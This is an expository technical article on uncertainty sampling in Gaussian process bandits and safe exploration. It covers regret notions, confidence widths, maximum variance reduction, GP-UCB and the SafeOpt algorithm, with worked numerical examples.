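# Uncertainty sampling for safe exploration in reinforcement learning, and the bandit guarantees behind it

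## Bandits, constrained decision problems and measured uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and observing the results. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping those trials harmless. For example, a robot should learn where the walls are without driving into them. Uncertainty sampling is a rule for choosing the trials, under which the agent takes its next measurement where its model of the environment is most uncertain.

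Uncertainty sampling has its strongest theoretical support in bandit problems, where a decision doesn't change the situation the agent faces next and mathematicians have proved how quickly the rule finds a nearly optimal choice. Researchers in safe exploration use the same rule, but the agent may pick the most uncertain option only from those it has already certified as safe. How much of the bandit guarantee still holds depends on how the two settings differ, and explaining the differences requires some definitions.

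### Bandits and regret

Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes the basic problem with K actions, or arms, and a fixed number of rounds. In each round the learner picks an arm and receives a reward drawn at random from that arm's distribution, which never changes. The learner does not know the distributions and learns nothing in that round about the arms it didn't pick. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. A gambler who plays only machine 1 cannot find out whether machine 2 is better, so the gambler has to use some pulls to explore.

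Engineers who want to set the cruising speed of a delivery robot could choose a speed, let the robot drive one test lap, score how quickly and smoothly it drove, and carry it back to the start. With ten speed settings, this is a bandit with ten arms. If the speed can be any number between 0 and 2 metres per second, it is a bandit over a continuous set. The learner picks a point $x_n$ and sees $y_n = f(x_n) + \varepsilon_n$, the value of an unknown function plus noise. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of finding the hottest spot in a building by switching on battery-powered sensors one at a time. The engineers can't try infinitely many speeds, so they have to learn something about 1.1 metres per second from a lap at 1.0. Every proof in this area therefore begins by assuming that $f$ is smooth in some precise sense.

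There are two ways to score a learner. Write $x^*$ for the best point and $\hat{x}_N$ for the point the learner recommends after N measurements. Simple regret is the shortfall of the recommendation:

$$r_N = f(x^*) - f(\hat{x}_N).$$

Cumulative regret adds up the shortfall of every choice along the way:

$$R_N = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big( f(x^*) - f(x_n) \big).$$

Whether cumulative or simple regret matters depends on whether losses during testing count. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts a trial of treatments for a severe disease with the development of a face cream. Every patient in the trial who gets the worse treatment is a loss, so cumulative regret matters. The cream's maker tests several formulas before selling any, so only the quality of the formula it finally sells matters, which simple regret measures.

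The two goals also conflict. Bubeck and colleagues proved that, with a finite number of arms, a smaller guaranteed cumulative regret forces a larger simple regret. If an algorithm's cumulative regret grows only like $\log N$, the best possible rate, its simple regret shrinks no faster than a power of N on at least one ordering of the arms. Uniform testing makes simple regret shrink exponentially. The difference arises because an algorithm with low cumulative regret soon stops testing arms with low estimated rewards, so it rarely corrects an estimate that was too low. This result applies to large N, and algorithms built for cumulative regret can still make the better recommendation after a small or moderate number of rounds.

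### When an action changes what comes next

If the same robot has to drive a delivery route through a warehouse, with nobody to carry it back after each decision, the standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (here the robot's position and speed), a set of actions (steering and motor commands), a reward for each state and action, and a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. In the episodic version, the agent follows a policy for $T$ steps, called an episode, and then starts again. The sequence of states it passes through is a trajectory.

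A bandit is the extreme case of this scheme. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (2026) describes it as a degenerate MDP with a single state, where the agent's actions do not affect future rewards. A bad speed on the test lap affects only that lap, but a wrong turn on the route can determine what the robot is able to try for the rest of the episode.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, distinguish their problem from earlier work on safe bandits, where the learner may play any arm at any time. In their problem, the learner must reach a state before measuring it. If a warehouse robot is most uncertain about the far corridor, it has to drive there, and everything on the way has to be safe as well. The robot may also get stuck. A ramp into the loading bay can be safe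 to roll down but too steep to climb, so a robot at the bottom can't continue exploring, even though it has broken no safety rule. Much of reinforcement learning rules out such cases by assuming that some policy leads from any state to any other. If the robot doesn't know the transition rule, it can choose only a policy, and the states it measures depend on chance and on transitions it doesn't know.

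In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) judge the theory of exploration "essentially complete" for the worst-case questions they ask about problems with one decision per round, but they present their chapters on long-horizon problems as the current frontier.

### Two meanings of safety

Safety usually enters the model as a cost $c(s,a)$ alongside the reward. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, give the example of a navigating robot that incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget $d$:

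$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d.$$

Other work requires a safety limit to hold in every visited state. Turchetta and colleagues require a safety feature of the terrain to lie above a threshold $h$ wherever their simulated rover goes. In *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) similarly require an unknown function $g$ to satisfy $g(x_n) \ge h$ in every round of a bandit problem. They measure regret against the best action for which $g$ exceeds $h$ by at least a small margin ε, because no learner with noisy measurements can determine whether actions right at the threshold are safe.

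A policy can meet a budget on expected cost but fail a limit on every state, or the reverse. Suppose policy A bumps into a shelf once in every tenth run, while policy B has ten bumps in one run out of a hundred and none in the rest. Both average 0.1 bumps per run, so both meet a budget of $d = 0.1$. Only B meets a rule that 95 percent of runs must be free of bumps. A budget of $d = 0.05$ is enough to enforce that rule, because the probability of any bump is never larger than the expected number of bumps. But this tighter budget also excludes B, which satisfies the rule. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, class the expected count as a conservative approximation for this reason, and Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also stress that the two formulations are not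 equivalent.

*FISAR* (2020) rewrites a limit on each state and action as a limit on cumulative cost, where the cost counts violations and the budget is zero. The two constraints are then equivalent because a count cannot be negative, so if its average is zero, violations have probability zero. However, the count jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit, whereas the ActSafe proof by As and colleagues assumes a cost that changes at a bounded rate.

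Probability also enters these statements in two places. It can be part of the constraint itself. One constraint that Mestres and colleagues treat requires the robot to stay inside a safe region for a whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$, which allows for bad luck during the run, such as a wheel slipping. The phrase "with high probability" in a theorem usually concerns the data the agent has learned from. Their bound on violations during training holds with high probability because the algorithm estimates costs from a finite number of runs, and an unlucky sample can mislead it. In the model of Turchetta and colleagues, the transitions are known and deterministic, so the remaining risk is that noisy readings have misled the agent about the terrain.

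For either kind of safety, a method may guarantee only that its final policy is safe. Safe exploration requires every policy $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_N$ that the agent deploys while learning to satisfy the constraint, including the early ones, which it chose knowing almost nothing. Wachi and colleagues tabulated which algorithms guarantee this. Under an expected-cost budget, they list only one that learns online with a guarantee during training, compared with seven under a fixed limit at every step. Mestres and colleagues observed in 2026 that the familiar algorithms for the budget version still generally give no such guarantee. As and colleagues aim to satisfy the budget and stay safe throughout learning. This is impossible without prior knowledge, so the agent needs a safe seed, some behaviour known in advance to be acceptable, from which it can enlarge its safe set.

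### Gaussian processes and epistemic uncertainty

To certify anything it has not yet tried, the agent needs a model that estimates how far off its predictions may be. Most of the theory uses a Gaussian process, which gives a mean prediction $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every input $x$. The kernel $k(x,x')$ is a function that specifies how strongly the values at $x$ and $x'$ should resemble each other. Common kernels are high for nearby inputs and near zero for distant ones.

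After n measurements with readings $y_n = (y_1,\dots,y_n)^\top$, the formulas are

$$\mu_n(x) = k_n(x)^\top (K_n + \lambda^2 I)^{-1} y_n,$$

$$\sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_n(x)^\top (K_n + \lambda^2 I)^{-1} k_n(x).$$

Here $k_n(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the n measured points, $K_n$ is the matrix of kernel values among those points, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda^2$ is the noise variance the model assumes. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance is $k(x,x)$ before any measurements and falls by an amount that depends on how close the measured points are to $x$.

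The readings appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. Suppose the engineers test one speed, 1.0 metres per second, with noise variance 0.1 and a kernel that has $k(x,x)=1$ and falls to 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and to 0.14 at a distance of 1.0. The standard deviation, initially 1 everywhere, drops to 0.30 at the tested speed, 0.82 at 1.5 metres per second and 0.99 at 2.0. If the lap scored 0.8 above average, the model predicts a good result at 1.5 as well, and if it scored 0.8 below, the model predicts a bad one, but the three standard deviations are the same in both cases.

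An engineer who only wants to reduce σ could therefore write the whole test schedule before the first lap. She can't plan it all in advance if she re-estimates the kernel as readings come in, or if safety requires her to use those readings to decide which speeds the robot may try.

The quantity σ measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. It does not include noise, which more data does not remove. After ten laps at 1.0 metres per second, the model's variance at that speed is about 0.01, but the score of an eleventh lap will still scatter around the true value with variance 0.1. An agent that sought out noise could spend forever on a slippery patch of floor without learning anything more.

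σ has a meaning even if the robot's true score function is not a random draw from any Gaussian process. In *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits*, Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues (2021) show that $\sigma_n^2(x)$ is the sum of a noise term and the largest squared error that a prediction at $x$ from noise-free readings could make, over all functions up to a fixed level of complexity. Where σ is large, the model's prediction could therefore still be far off for some function within that limit.

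### Where the name comes from

Lewis and Gale (1994) coined the term "uncertainty sampling" in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. They wanted to sort newswire headlines into categories without paying people to label hundreds of thousands of them. Their program fitted a classifier to a few labelled headlines, estimated the probability that each remaining headline belonged to the category, and selected those with probabilities nearest 0.5 for labelling. It began with three positive examples and added four labels in each of 249 rounds, for 999 in all. In the category "bonds", which covered 470 of 319,463 training headlines, a random sample of that size would contain one or two positives. At best, uncertainty sampling cut the number of labels needed for a given accuracy by a factor of 500.

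The idea was slightly older than the 1994 name. Earlier work on "query by committee" drew two classifiers at random from those that fitted the data and requested a label wherever they disagreed. Lewis and Gale used one classifier for practicality, but conceded that a single classifier tends to underestimate its true uncertainty. A probability near 0.5 also mixes two kinds of uncertainty that a Gaussian process separates. It can mean that the classifier was trained on too few similar headlines, or that the headline is ambiguous and would remain so however many labels were added. Safe-exploration methods also sample where uncertainty is high, but they measure only epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data can reduce.

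In statistics the same idea belongs to experimental design, the study of which measurements to take in order to learn the most. Srinivas and colleagues note that, for a Gaussian process, repeatedly adding the measurement that reveals the most about $f$ amounts to picking the point with the largest σ each time. The maximum information gain $\gamma_N$, the most that N measurements can reveal about $f$, sets the scale of their regret bounds. Foster and Rakhlin leave experimental design out of their account of decision making because its learner earns no reward along the way. Srinivas and colleagues thought the largest-σ rule wasteful for finding a maximum, since it takes measurements in regions that are plainly poor. That criticism is fair under cumulative regret, but Vakili and colleagues, who studied the same rule as "maximum variance reduction", scored it by simple regret, which does not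 penalize measuring poor points along the way.

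## What uncertainty sampling guarantees in a bandit without constraints

In maximum variance reduction (MVR), the version of uncertainty sampling that Vakili and colleagues analysed, the learner takes N measurements, each at the point with the largest current standard deviation:

$$x_n = \arg\max_{x} \sigma_{n-1}(x).$$

After the last round, uncertainty sampling computes the mean prediction $\mu_N$ from all the readings and recommends the point with the highest prediction, $\hat{x}_N = \arg\max_x \mu_N(x)$. The readings affect only this recommendation, because σ does not depend on them.

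In a simple example, four arms have true mean rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The model treats the arms as independent, each with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1. After $m$ pulls, an arm's variance is $1/(1+m)$, so the arm with the fewest pulls is always the most uncertain, and MVR pulls the arms in rotation. After 400 rounds, each arm has had 100 pulls and has a σ of $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1.

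### Why the uncertainty shrinks everywhere

The proof starts with a fact about any sequence of measurements, however the learner chose them. The information that N readings carry about $f$ is $\tfrac12 \log\det(I + \lambda^{-2}K_N)$, and the maximum information gain $\gamma_N$ is the largest value this can take over all choices of N points. Srinivas and colleagues rewrote the expression as a sum over rounds:

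$$\tfrac12 \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log\!\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_{n-1}^2(x_n)}{\lambda^2}\right) \le \gamma_N.$$

A reading adds a lot of information if the model's uncertainty at that point was large compared with the noise, and almost none if it was small.

Suppose the prior variance is at most 1, as in the example. Every variance $s$ in the sum then lies between 0 and 1. On that range the curve $\log(1+s/\lambda^2)$ bends downwards, so it lies above the straight line between its endpoints, which is $s\log(1+1/\lambda^2)$. Replacing each logarithm by the smaller straight-line value gives a limit on the summed variances:

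$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \sigma_{n-1}^2(x_n) \le \frac{2\gamma_N}{\log(1+\lambda^{-2})}.$$

The next step is the only one that uses the sampling rule. Take any point $x$ and any round $n$. More data never raises the variance, so $\sigma_N^2(x) \le \sigma_{n-1}^2(x)$. The learner measured $x_n$ because it had the largest variance at the time, so $\sigma_{n-1}^2(x) \le \sigma_{n-1}^2(x_n)$. The final variance at $x$ is therefore no larger than any of the N terms in the sum, which means it is no larger than their average. Dividing the limit on the sum by N gives

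$$\max_x \sigma_N^2(x) \le \frac{2\gamma_N}{N\log(1+\lambda^{-2})}.$$

In the four-arm case, $\gamma_{400} = 2\log 101 \approx 9.2$. The 400 variances add up to 20.7, below the limit of 26.6. Their average is 0.052, and the largest variance left at the end is 0.0099. Most of the slack in the bound on the final variance comes from the averaging, because the average includes the first few rounds, when the variances were much larger.

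This argument fails for a learner that concentrates on promising points, because a neglected point could keep a large variance even though the summed variances would still be small. The argument also needs the exact maximum of σ in each round, which can be hard to find on a continuous domain. Vakili and colleagues searched a grid in their experiments. They warn that a general-purpose optimizer would be faster but would invalidate the bounds, since it may miss the maximum.

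MVR is also close to the most informative plan. Finding the N points that together reveal the most about $f$ is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist. Srinivas and colleagues point out that picking the point with the largest σ each time collects at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent, of $\gamma_N$. This guarantee holds because a measurement adds less information the more data the learner already has.

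### From uncertainty to simple regret

Suppose that, with high probability, the true function lies within β standard deviations of the prediction at every point, so that $|f(x)-\mu_N(x)| \le \beta\sigma_N(x)$. The simple regret splits into three differences:

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat{x}_N) = \big[f(x^*)-\mu_N(x^*)\big] + \big[\mu_N(x^*)-\mu_N(\hat{x}_N)\big] + \big[\mu_N(\hat{x}_N)-f(\hat{x}_N)\big].$$

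The middle one is zero or negative, because $\hat{x}_N$ has the highest prediction. Each of the others is at most β times a standard deviation, so

$$r_N \le 2\beta \max_x \sigma_N(x) \le 2\beta\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma_N}{N\log(1+\lambda^{-2})}}.$$

If β grows only logarithmically, simple regret shrinks like $\sqrt{\gamma_N/N}$. If β itself grows like $\sqrt{\gamma_N}$, the same argument gives only $\gamma_N/\sqrt{N}$.

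### Two confidence widths

A bound on β requires an assumption about $f$. Vakili and colleagues assume that the norm of $f$ is at most a known number B. This norm is taken in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that the kernel generates. For the four independent arms, it is the square root of the summed squared means, $\sqrt{1.75} \approx 1.32$. For the Matérn kernels, a common family with a smoothness parameter ν, it is roughly the total size of the derivatives of $f$ up to order $\nu + d/2$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. If B is too small, the confidence intervals can be invalid. The noise terms must also be independent, with tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R.

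The prediction $\mu_n(x)$ is a weighted sum of the readings, $\sum_i \zeta_i(x)\,y_i$, so its error has one part that would remain without noise and another that comes from the noise. The first part is at most $B\sigma_n(x)$. The second is $\sum_i \zeta_i(x)\,\varepsilon_i$. If the learner chose the measurement points without using the readings, the weights $\zeta_i(x)$ are fixed numbers, and the sum behaves like a Gaussian variable with standard deviation at most $R\sigma_n(x)/\lambda$. This gives the narrow width for non-adaptive sampling:

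$$\beta = B + \frac{R}{\lambda}\sqrt{2\log\frac{1}{\delta}}.$$

Each side of the confidence interval holds at one fixed point with probability at least $1-\delta$. The best point $x^*$ is fixed, but the recommended point depends on the readings, so the proof needs an interval that holds at every candidate simultaneously. For $M$ candidates, replacing $\delta$ by $\delta/M$ is enough, and this adds only $\log M$ under the square root in $\beta$. On a continuous domain, Vakili and colleagues use a fine grid whose size grows as a power of $N$, and $\beta$ then grows like $\sqrt{\log(N^d/\delta)}$. The grid is used only in the proof, so the learner never has to construct it.

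If the choice of points depends on earlier readings, the weights and the noise are no longer independent. Suppose an arm has a true mean of 0 and noise of variance 1. A learner stops pulling the arm if the first reading is negative, and otherwise pulls it once more and averages the two readings. Its estimate of the mean averages about −0.2, even though each reading is unbiased, because the learner keeps a negative first reading as its estimate but averages a positive one with a new reading.

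Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, give the standard width for adaptive sampling. With $\gamma_n$ defined as above, it is

$$\beta = B + \frac{R}{\lambda}\sqrt{2\Big(\gamma_n + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

This width is valid for all points and all rounds at once, whatever rule the learner uses to choose points. The extra term $\gamma_n$ comes from that generality, and it is why the earlier analyses ended at $\gamma_N/\sqrt{N}$. Those analyses covered algorithms that use the readings to decide where to measure next, so they needed the adaptive width. MVR doesn't use the readings to choose points, so Vakili and colleagues could use the narrow width. This advantage disappears in reinforcement learning when the states an agent reaches depend on chance.

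The difference is noticeable even with four arms. At 95 percent confidence for all four arms after 400 pulls, the narrow β is about 4.5, which bounds simple regret by 0.90, and the adaptive β is about 6.3, which bounds it by 1.25. Neither bound guarantees that MVR picks the best arm, because a wrong arm has a simple regret of only 0.5. MVR needs about 1,300 pulls with the narrow width and about 3,200 with the adaptive one to bring the bound below 0.5.

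SupKernelUCB, an algorithm from 2013, had already reached $\sqrt{\gamma_N/N}$ for a finite set of points by using independent batches of readings, but Vakili and colleagues cite several reports that it performs poorly in practice. Their own proof covers continuous domains and a much simpler algorithm. It also extends to noise with somewhat heavier tails, though the bound then gains another logarithmic factor.

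For several years it was unclear whether the $\gamma_n$ in the adaptive width was necessary or a weakness of the proofs. Hu and Simchi-Levi showed in November 2026 that no width valid for every kernel can avoid it. They constructed an adaptive sampling plan and a kernel on a two-dimensional domain, the sum of a linear and a periodic kernel, for which, with probability at least 6/11, the error at a point fixed in advance is at least of order $B + (R/\lambda)\sqrt{\gamma_n}$ standard deviations. A narrower adaptive width could still exist for the widely used squared exponential and Matérn kernels.

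### How fast the bound shrinks

The value of these bounds depends on how quickly $\gamma_N$ grows, and the kernel determines that. A kernel is equivalent to a list of basis functions with decreasing weights. If the weights fall quickly, a few basis functions describe almost everything $f$ can do, and a learner soon runs out of things to discover. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, bounded the information in the first few basis functions separately from the small remainder. For the squared exponential kernel, which assumes a very smooth function, and for the Matérn kernels, they obtained

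$$\gamma_N^{\mathrm{SE}} = O\big((\log N)^{d+1}\big), \qquad \gamma_N^{\text{Matérn}} = \tilde{O}\big(N^{d/(2\nu+d)}\big).$$

The tilde hides logarithmic factors. The Matérn rate matches a known lower bound up to such factors. It also improves on the original estimate by Srinivas and colleagues, lowering the exponent of N from 0.55 to 0.29 when $d=2$ and $\nu=2.5$.

Substituting the Matérn rate into the two regret bounds gives

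$$\frac{\gamma_N}{\sqrt{N}} \approx N^{\frac{d-2\nu}{2(2\nu+d)}}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{\gamma_N}{N}} \approx N^{-\frac{\nu}{2\nu+d}}.$$

The exponent on the left is negative only if $\nu > d/2$. For rougher functions or more dimensions, the older bound grows with $N$, so it does not show that the learner approaches the best value. The exponent on the right is negative for every $\nu$ and $d$. The table gives the rates for a squared exponential kernel and for a Matérn kernel in two and six dimensions. The Matérn rows omit logarithmic factors.

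| Kernel | Growth of $\gamma_N$ | Older bound $\gamma_N/\sqrt{N}$ | MVR bound $\sqrt{\gamma_N/N}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | $(\log N)^{d+1}$ | $(\log N)^{d+1}/\sqrt{N}$ | $(\log N)^{(d+1)/2}/\sqrt{N}$ |
| Matérn, $\nu=2.5$, $d=2$ | $N^{0.29}$ | $N^{-0.21}$ | $N^{-0.36}$ |
| Matérn, $\nu=2.5$, $d=6$ | $N^{0.55}$ | $N^{0.05}$ | $N^{-0.23}$ |

Convergence can still be slow. Halving the MVR bound takes about 7 times as many measurements in the two-dimensional Matérn case and about 21 times as many in six dimensions.

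No algorithm can do much better, as Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017) proved in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*. They considered functions with a single bump of height 2ε at an unknown place and low values elsewhere. A learner that wants a simple regret below ε has to find the bump. The norm limit B prevents the bump from being arbitrarily narrow. For a Matérn kernel its width is at least of order $(\varepsilon/B)^{1/\nu}$, which leaves about $(B/\varepsilon)^{d/\nu}$ places where it could be. Detecting a bump of that height through noise of variance $R^2$ takes about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ readings per place. The product is the number of measurements that any algorithm needs:

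$$N = \Omega\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\frac{B}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{d/\nu}\right).$$

With B and R fixed, this is $(1/\varepsilon)^{2+d/\nu}$, and MVR needs the same power of $1/\varepsilon$ times a logarithmic factor. For the squared exponential kernel, the lower bound is $(1/\varepsilon)^2(\log(1/\varepsilon))^{d/2}$ and MVR needs at most $(1/\varepsilon)^2(\log(1/\varepsilon))^{d+2}$. These bounds also differ only by a logarithmic factor, $(\log(1/\varepsilon))^{d/2+2}$, but its power increases with the dimension.

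These comparisons concern the growth in N. The original MVR bound was less accurate in how it depended on the noise and on B, and Iwazaki and Takeno (2025) corrected this in *Improved Regret Analysis in Gaussian Process Bandits*. They noticed that the averaging step works for any subset of the rounds, because the final variance is no larger than any single term. So they left out the rounds in which σ at the measured point exceeded λ. There are at most $3\gamma_N$ such rounds, and once N is at least $6\gamma_N$ the others give

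$$\max_x \sigma_N(x) \le 4\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_N}{N}}.$$

The improvement matters when λ is small. With $\lambda^2 = 0.0001$, the multiplier of $\gamma_N/N$ in the variance bound falls from 0.22 to 0.0016. With $\lambda^2=1$, as in the four-arm case, the older bound is tighter.

If the readings contain no noise at all, the new bound yields a simple regret of about $N^{-\nu/d}$ for Matérn kernels, which is close to the best possible. It also reduces the cost of a large B. With λ fixed, β grows in proportion to B, and so does the regret bound. Iwazaki and Takeno set $\lambda^2$ in proportion to $1/B^2$. The factor λ in their variance bound then cancels the B in β, and B enters only through $\gamma_N$, which becomes larger when λ is small. The resulting Matérn bound is

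$$r_N = \tilde{O}\big(B^{\frac{d}{2\nu+d}}\,N^{-\frac{\nu}{2\nu+d}}\big),$$

and its dependence on B matches the lower bound of Scarlett and colleagues. With $\nu=2.5$ and $d=2$, a tenfold increase in B roughly doubles the bound, where previously it would have multiplied it by ten. Their theorem assumes a finite set of points and a B that does not grow too fast with N. A continuous domain costs another logarithmic factor. They also treat noise whose level changes from round to round, provided the learner finds out the level after each reading.

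### Good final answers and linear cumulative regret

In the four-arm case, 300 of the 400 pulls go to arms whose mean reward is 0.5 below that of the best arm, so the cumulative regret is 150. It grows by 0.375 per round for as long as the learner continues, reaching 1,500 after 4,000 pulls, even when the readings leave no real doubt about which arm is best. However, after 400 pulls the learner recommends a wrong arm in fewer than one run in a thousand, because the estimates for the best arm and any other arm differ by 0.5 on average, and the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of only 0.14. This is far better than the confidence bound of 0.90 suggests.

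Amani and colleagues give a similar example for a linear bandit, where the reward is $\theta^\top x$ for an unknown vector θ and the learner may choose any of the standard basis vectors $e_1, \dots, e_d$. Measuring $e_i$ reduces the uncertainty about the i-th component of θ. The rule always selects the direction with the least data, so it cycles through the basis vectors forever and its cumulative regret is linear. The four arms are the special case $\theta = (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. Vakili and colleagues also acknowledge that MVR has linear cumulative regret.

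Upper confidence bound methods avoid this by including the predicted reward in the choice. The Gaussian process version, GP-UCB, which Srinivas and colleagues introduced, measures

$$x_n = \arg\max_x \; \mu_{n-1}(x) + \beta\,\sigma_{n-1}(x).$$

A point can win because it is uncertain or because its prediction is high. If the confidence intervals hold, the winning score is at least $f(x^*)$, since the score of $x^*$ itself is at least that high. The true value at $x_n$ is at most $2\beta\sigma_{n-1}(x_n)$ below the score, so the regret in round $n$ is at most $2\beta\sigma_{n-1}(x_n)$. A poor point can therefore win only while the model is still uncertain about it. Adding up the rounds and applying the same limit on the summed variances gives

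$$R_N \le \beta\sqrt{\frac{8N\gamma_N}{\log(1+\lambda^{-2})}}.$$

The two proofs use this limit differently. In the MVR proof, σ at the measured point bounds the uncertainty at every other point, whereas in the GP-UCB proof it bounds only the regret at the measured point.

Suppose β is held at 3, which is narrower than either proven width, and every reading equals its arm's mean. GP-UCB would then pull each poor arm 19 times in the first 400 rounds. Its cumulative regret would be 28.5, compared with 150 for MVR. After 4,000 rounds it would be 42, compared with 1,500. GP-UCB's estimates for the poor arms would be less precise than MVR's, because it would have almost stopped testing them. Srinivas and colleagues also tested GP-UCB on real data, searching for the warmest of 46 temperature sensors in an office building. When results were averaged over 2,000 sets of readings, GP-UCB had clearly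 lower average regret than a rule that used only the variance.

GP-UCB uses its readings to choose the next point, so its proof needs the adaptive width. Its cumulative regret bound is of order $\gamma_N\sqrt{N}$, and dividing by $N$ gives the older simple regret bound, $\gamma_N/\sqrt{N}$. The adaptive width is unnecessary if $f$ is a random draw from the Gaussian process. The model's uncertainty is then exactly right given the data, however the learner chose its points, and $\beta$ needs to grow only logarithmically. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) lowers the cumulative regret bound in that setting to about $\sqrt{N}$, but its author does not expect the argument to improve the worst case for a fixed function of bounded norm. Srinivas and colleagues note that, for the usual kernels, a random draw is rougher than the functions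 in the RKHS and has an infinite norm, so the two assumptions are incompatible.

For a fixed function, the weakness may lie in GP-UCB itself as well as in its analysis. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) contains a function on which two specific settings of GP-UCB have linear regret along a sequence of horizons, even though sublinear regret is achievable for the same class of functions. It is still unknown whether this can also happen with a Matérn kernel. Vakili and colleagues prove that MVR has the better guarantee, but they do not claim that it is the better algorithm in practice, even for simple regret. GP-UCB can do worse if it spends too long near a local maximum or if β is too conservative.

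Phased elimination combines the narrow width with low cumulative regret. As Iwazaki and Takeno describe it, the method divides the rounds into batches and runs MVR within each, so that the points in a batch do not depend on that batch's readings. After each batch, the learner discards every point whose upper confidence bound lies below the best lower confidence bound, and the next batch samples only the remaining points. The cumulative regret of phased elimination is of order $\sqrt{N\gamma_N}$ up to logarithmic factors, which is nearly optimal. In the four-arm case, with β at 4.5, the intervals separate after about 1,300 pulls. If a batch ends there, the learner drops the three poor arms after accumulating a regret of about 490, and every later pull goes to the best arm.

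## Safe bandits: sampling the widest confidence interval inside a growing safe set

A doctor adjusting an electrical stimulator on a patient's spinal cord must avoid painful settings, but MVR, GP-UCB and phased elimination may measure any point, however bad. In a safe bandit, every point the learner measures must satisfy $f(x_n) \ge h$ for a known threshold $h$, even though the learner does not know $f$. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the standard algorithm for this problem. Like MVR, SafeOpt measures where the confidence interval is widest, but it considers only points that it has certified as safe and that might be the best or help certify others as safe.

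### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt works on a finite set $D$ of candidates. It must be given in advance a safe seed $S_0$, which contains at least one candidate with a value above the threshold, and a Lipschitz constant $L$ for $f$. The values of $f$ at $x$ and $x'$ then differ by at most $L\,d(x,x')$, where $d(x,x')$ is the distance between them. Each round has four steps.

1. SafeOpt computes the interval $\mu \pm \beta\sigma$ at every candidate and intersects it with all earlier intervals there. The lower bound $\ell_n(x)$ can therefore only rise, and the upper bound $u_n(x)$ can only fall. In the seed, the lower bound starts at $h$.
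2. It certifies every candidate that lies close enough to a safe one:
$$S_n = \{x' \in D : \ell_n(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \text{ for some } x \in S_{n-1}\}.$$
3. It looks for two kinds of useful candidate in $S_n$. A possible maximizer has an upper bound at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set. An expander could certify something new if its true value were as high as its upper bound, which means that $u_n(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$ for some $x'$ outside $S_n$.
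4. Among the possible maximizers and expanders, it measures the candidate with the largest width $w_n(x) = u_n(x) - \ell_n(x)$.

When it stops, SafeOpt recommends the safe candidate with the highest lower bound.

Suppose the candidates lie 0.01 apart on a line, the threshold is 0, $L$ is 1, and the only seed is $x=0$, where the true value is 0.5. The model treats the candidates as unrelated, with a prior variance of 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1. Let β be 3, and let every reading equal the true value. One reading at the seed gives an interval of about 0.5 ± 0.3. The lower bound of 0.2 certifies every candidate within 0.2 of the seed, because a function that changes by at most 1 per unit can't drop below 0 within that distance. After 36 readings the interval is 0.5 ± 0.05, and the lower bound of 0.45 certifies a radius of 0.45. More readings at the seed can't extend the radius beyond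 0.5.

To the right of the seed, the true value falls to 0.1 at $x=0.4$, stays there until 0.6, and then climbs to 1 at $x=1.5$. After one reading at 0.45, the upper bound there is 0.4. A true value that high would certify points up to $x=0.85$ as safe, so 0.45 is an expander and SafeOpt keeps sampling it. Once the interval at 0.45 narrows to ±0.05, the safe set reaches 0.50. Sampling each new edge to the same precision extends the set to 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.75, 0.95 and 1.35, and the next step adds the peak.

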